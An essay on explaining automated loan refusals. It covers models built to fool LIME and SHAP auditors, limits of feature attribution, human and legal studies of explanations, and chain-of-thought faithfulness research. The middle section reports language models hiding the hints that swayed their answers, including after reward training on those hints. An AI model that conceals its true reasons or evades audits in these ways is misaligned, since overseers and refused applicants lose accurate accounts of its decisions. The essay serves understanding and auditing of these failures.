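
### A model built to fool its explainers

A dishonest lender can exploit the made-up applicants that LIME and SHAP rely on. LIME might change two missed payments to 2.37, a number that no real application contains. The lender could write a program that refuses people by nationality when the number of missed payments is whole and uses the respectable points score otherwise. The program would discriminate against real applicants, while LIME would mostly be testing the points score.

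Slack and colleagues built a more general version of this trick. They began with discriminatory models that used only race for two crime datasets and only gender for a German credit dataset. They then trained a second model to recognise made-up cases, and whenever it detected one, a harmless rule gave the answer instead. That rule relied on a decoy, which was a fact unrelated to race for the crime datasets and the size of the repayments relative to income for the German loans.

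| Dataset | Cases | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 91% | 85% |

The percentages are the share of test cases in which the attack, using one decoy, removed race or gender from first place in the explanation. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the 0.42 shifted to the decoy. With two decoys, the attack on SHAP succeeded less often, in 67 per cent of COMPAS cases and 71 per cent of Communities and Crime cases.

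The models that fooled LIME made the same decisions about real people as the original discriminating models in every test case. Those designed to fool SHAP matched the originals in only 75 to 91 per cent of cases, so fooling SHAP meant discriminating a little less consistently.

An auditor could expose these models without any explanation method by counting the decisions for each group, since a model that decides entirely by race produces results for real people that divide entirely by race. A subtler bias would be harder to find this way, and a refused applicant can't do the count if she sees only her own explanation.

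### What an attribution cannot establish

Honest lenders can also end up giving misleading attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on every method that has two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the result and the average result for the references.
- It is linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate contributions from each fact, a fact's share depends only on its own contribution.

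SHAP has both properties, and so does another common method, Integrated Gradients. People have often treated these properties as reasons to trust the methods.

Suppose two models both give 30 points for an income of £30,000 and 40 points for £40,000. If an applicant who earns £30,000 is compared with a reference applicant who earns £40,000, completeness requires income to have a share of −10 in both models. In one model, the points rise steadily, reaching 31 at £31,000. In the other, they fall to 29 at £31,000 before rising to 40. The attributions are identical, even though a £1,000 pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

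Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks of ordinary complexity are flexible enough to contain such pairs. Someone who sees only the attribution may therefore do no better than a coin toss at deciding whether a fact should go up or down, or whether the model is sensitive to it at all. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry criteria had no effect on the outcome, an inference that is not valid in general.

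The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that SHAP is wrong half of the time on the models people use, although the researchers also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. It also excludes linear models. If the applicant knows that the invented score is linear, she can recover the correct weight by dividing the share of −10 by the £10,000 gap between her income and the reference. This works for any gap other than zero.

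Another response is to give shares to groups of facts instead of to each fact separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this and proves that ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions when the facts are correlated. Changing either fact alone for the approved reference applicant, who had £60,000 and no missed payments, left the approval in place. "Half each" is therefore an odd description of the refusal, whereas a grouped explanation could attribute it to both facts together.

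To find out how a different income would change the result, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply running the model with different incomes, as many times as necessary. Counterfactual explanations already work this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Each one describes a result the model actually gives, though it may not be the result the applicant most needs to know about.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

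A lender could also ask a language model to explain the refusal. If the model receives the points table, it only has to put the table into words, and anyone can check its text against the numbers. If it receives only the application and the decision, it has to guess the rule.

An explanation is hardest to check when the language model made the decision itself. If asked why, it might output, "Two missed payments suggest a high risk of default." That sounds sensible, but so would a reason based on the applicant's income. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 also sounded sensible, but it didn't match how the model computed the sum. A tester can learn more by changing one fact, running the model again and, if the decision changes, checking whether the stated reasons mention that fact.

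Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

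In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fault without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they used separate conversations to ask models paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. They found clear signs of this in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model looks unreliable in the hint experiment but almost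 perfect in this one. The hint experiment counts only cases in which something improper had already influenced the answer, while the paired questions cover ordinary use.

The difficulty of the task also matters. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiments with clues that models could use only by working through them in writing, and the models' output almost always showed that they had used the clues. This is less reassuring for loans, because a name or address can count against an applicant without any written working, and so could easily be missing from the model's stated reasons. All of these models are now well over a year old, so the percentages may not apply to the ones that lenders could use today.

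### What people do with an explanation

People can find an explanation satisfying without learning much from it. Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who saw counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who saw none, but no better than those who saw causal explanations ("because her income was low"). Yet they trusted the counterfactuals more than the causal explanations and were more satisfied with them. A lender that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore pick the format people like best without helping them understand more. The study also found that people understood explanations about categories more readily than explanations about quantities.

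In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues studied a loan scenario with 267 participants. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. In their comments, some participants wanted more detail and others felt overloaded by the information.

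These participants were judging imaginary decisions, and none of them had to use an explanation to overturn a wrong one. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a model's workings made some of its mistakes harder to notice. In Arkansas, the few people who won their appeals mostly relied on procedural arguments rather than finding a fault in the calculation. Professionals can struggle with explanations too. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes studies in which lawyers saw legal texts with highlighting on the passages that had most influenced an AI system's classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and arguments, and were unsure how to interpret the highlighting.

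*The explanation dialogues* (2025) is a study of what legal scholars expect of explanations under the GDPR. It treats comprehensibility as a legal condition, because people who cannot understand an explanation cannot use the rights that depend on it. On that view, the best test of an explanation would be whether refused applicants use it to find and correct mistakes.

### Was the refusal wrong?

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post about the case of CK and her phone contract, reports that the mathematics of popular explanation methods prevents them from showing people whether a decision was wrong. The claim comes from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), which proves a narrower result.

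They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. It is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would have repaid the loan, and *epistemically* incorrect if the true facts about her justify approval at the level of risk the lender has chosen to accept. Suppose the lender wants at least a 90 per cent chance of repayment. If 93 per cent of people with her income and payment record repay, refusing her is an epistemic error, even if she would have been one of the 7 per cent who don't.

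None of the usual explanations shows what proportion of such people repay. They describe the model, so a reader has to add her own beliefs about what a good model would do. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three combinations of a method and a belief:

- A counterfactual can conflict with the belief that similar people should get the same decision. With two missed payments, an applicant who earns £59,900 scores 49.9 and is refused, while one who earns £60,000 is approved. If £100 should not matter, one of these decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval.
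- LIME can conflict with a belief about direction. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan improves someone's chances, the model's estimate is probably off for somebody similar. It may still be right about her, and the error may not change anyone's decision.
- Anchors, a method that looks for facts that almost always fix the decision for similar people, can conflict with a belief about sufficient reasons. "Two missed payments and an income under £60,000" is such a set of facts for a refusal. Someone who thinks that a £50,000 salary is enough for a loan will conclude that the lender is making a mistake about somebody.

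In each case, the researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the conflict can reveal an error somewhere near the applicant. They also give a counterexample for each in which the decision about the applicant herself is correct. The proofs assume that her belief is right, but it may be wrong. For instance, a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old. The researchers expect other methods to have the same limit but have not proved it.

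They propose three other kinds of evidence that could justify changing a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. Imagine that the lender trains ten models by the same process, all equally accurate, and that seven refuse the applicant and three approve her. Whichever answer is correct, at least three of the ten are wrong. If the lender has no reason to prefer the model it happened to use, the chance that this model is wrong about her is at least 30 per cent:

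```
chance of error ≥ smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)
```

This gives the applicant a good argument for a second look. It doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, since the seven models may be the correct ones.

Incorrect data give the applicant stronger evidence for challenging the refusal. If one of the missed payments belonged to another person with the same name, her score would be 35 and the refusal would stand. If both payments belonged to that person, her score would be 50, and the lender couldn't keep refusing her without doubting its own rule. To find out which errors matter, applicants would need to see the data the lender used and be allowed to test the model with a limited number of other inputs.

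The third kind is evidence that the model never considered. The applicant might prove that she missed both payments because her bank's systems had failed. The model can't take this into account, so she would have to persuade a person that it shows she is more likely to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence, partly because it lets them express their point of view. No court has yet recognized all of these rights. The researchers also acknowledge that training extra models, answering queries and reading submissions would cost lenders money and could expose their methods.

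### When a counterfactual is enough to challenge a decision

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they require an explanation only to give someone enough evidence to demand a review, not to prove that the decision should be reversed. A statement such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can meet that standard. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left such ethical grounds aside, so the two papers are compatible.

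The counterfactuals that help a person challenge a decision are rarely the ones that help her get a better result next time. Advice has to concern things she can change, such as her income, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as her race or age. So a program that looks for the smallest practical change will tend to leave out the counterfactual she would need to challenge the decision.

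One such statement also isn't enough to rule out discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Two characteristics give three combinations to check, and ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023. The lender also has a motive to choose harmless explanations, a practice that Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

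Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for nearly the same thing, and it resembles the repeated testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In the invented loan case, the applicant could learn with three questions that one fewer missed payment would not have helped, but two fewer or double the income would have. The limit helps protect lenders, because a competitor with enough answers could copy the model, but applicants might use up their questions before reaching the one that reveals a problem.

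### The "regulatory fiction" argument

The blog post's other claim, that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction", comes from Górski. He means that a company can formally comply with a duty to explain while the customer learns nothing useful. A list of weights, for example, might satisfy the company's lawyers even if a typical customer could not use it. He thinks publishing the source code, parameters and training data would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to connect them to the customer's situation.

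Górski argues that companies should justify their decisions as courts do, not that they should explain less. A judge must state the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe how her neurons fired or what mood she was in that day. If she relies on an expert, she cannot simply report that the expert has decided. He thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

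Górski's legal argument rests mainly on the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which according to SmarterArticles applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the customer can ask for a clear explanation of the processing's logic, risks, significance and effects. This right also covers decisions that are only partly automated, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only those based solely on automated processing. He concludes that the right replaces Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer credit.

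A justification of the invented refusal might read:

> We must check that you can afford the loan. You missed two payments, and we require an income of at least £60,000 from customers with that record because they default more often. You earn £30,000. You can ask a member of staff to review this decision, and you can send us any evidence we have not seen.

Most applicants would find this more useful than a table of Shapley values. But the £60,000 figure in the letter is a counterfactual, which a technical method can supply. Górski's criticism therefore applies more to weights and formulas than to technical explanations in general. He also describes counterfactuals and advice on recourse as ways to give people knowledge they can act on.

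*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the AI Act's requirements into properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and ranks existing explanation methods by how well they provide them. The ranking could help a company avoid the worst methods, but it would not answer Górski's objection that a faithful description of a model may still give the customer no reason to accept the decision.

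Huang and Grote report the opposite objection from some philosophers, that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than the officials and companies that used to make such decisions. Górski's comparison with judges partly answers this objection, because he asks lenders for the kind of reasons that courts already give. But many human lenders never gave reasons of that quality.

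The greater risk of replacing explanation with justification is that anyone can write a good justification for a decision made on other grounds. The lender that secretly refused people by nationality could send the letter above to every refused applicant who had missed two payments. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) similarly objects that a person who challenges the output of LIME or SHAP is challenging an approximation of the model built by a different system. A letter written by the lender's staff could have even less connection to the model. The Court of Justice asked for the procedure "actually applied", so somebody with access to the model would still have to check that the £60,000 in the letter is the figure the lender uses.
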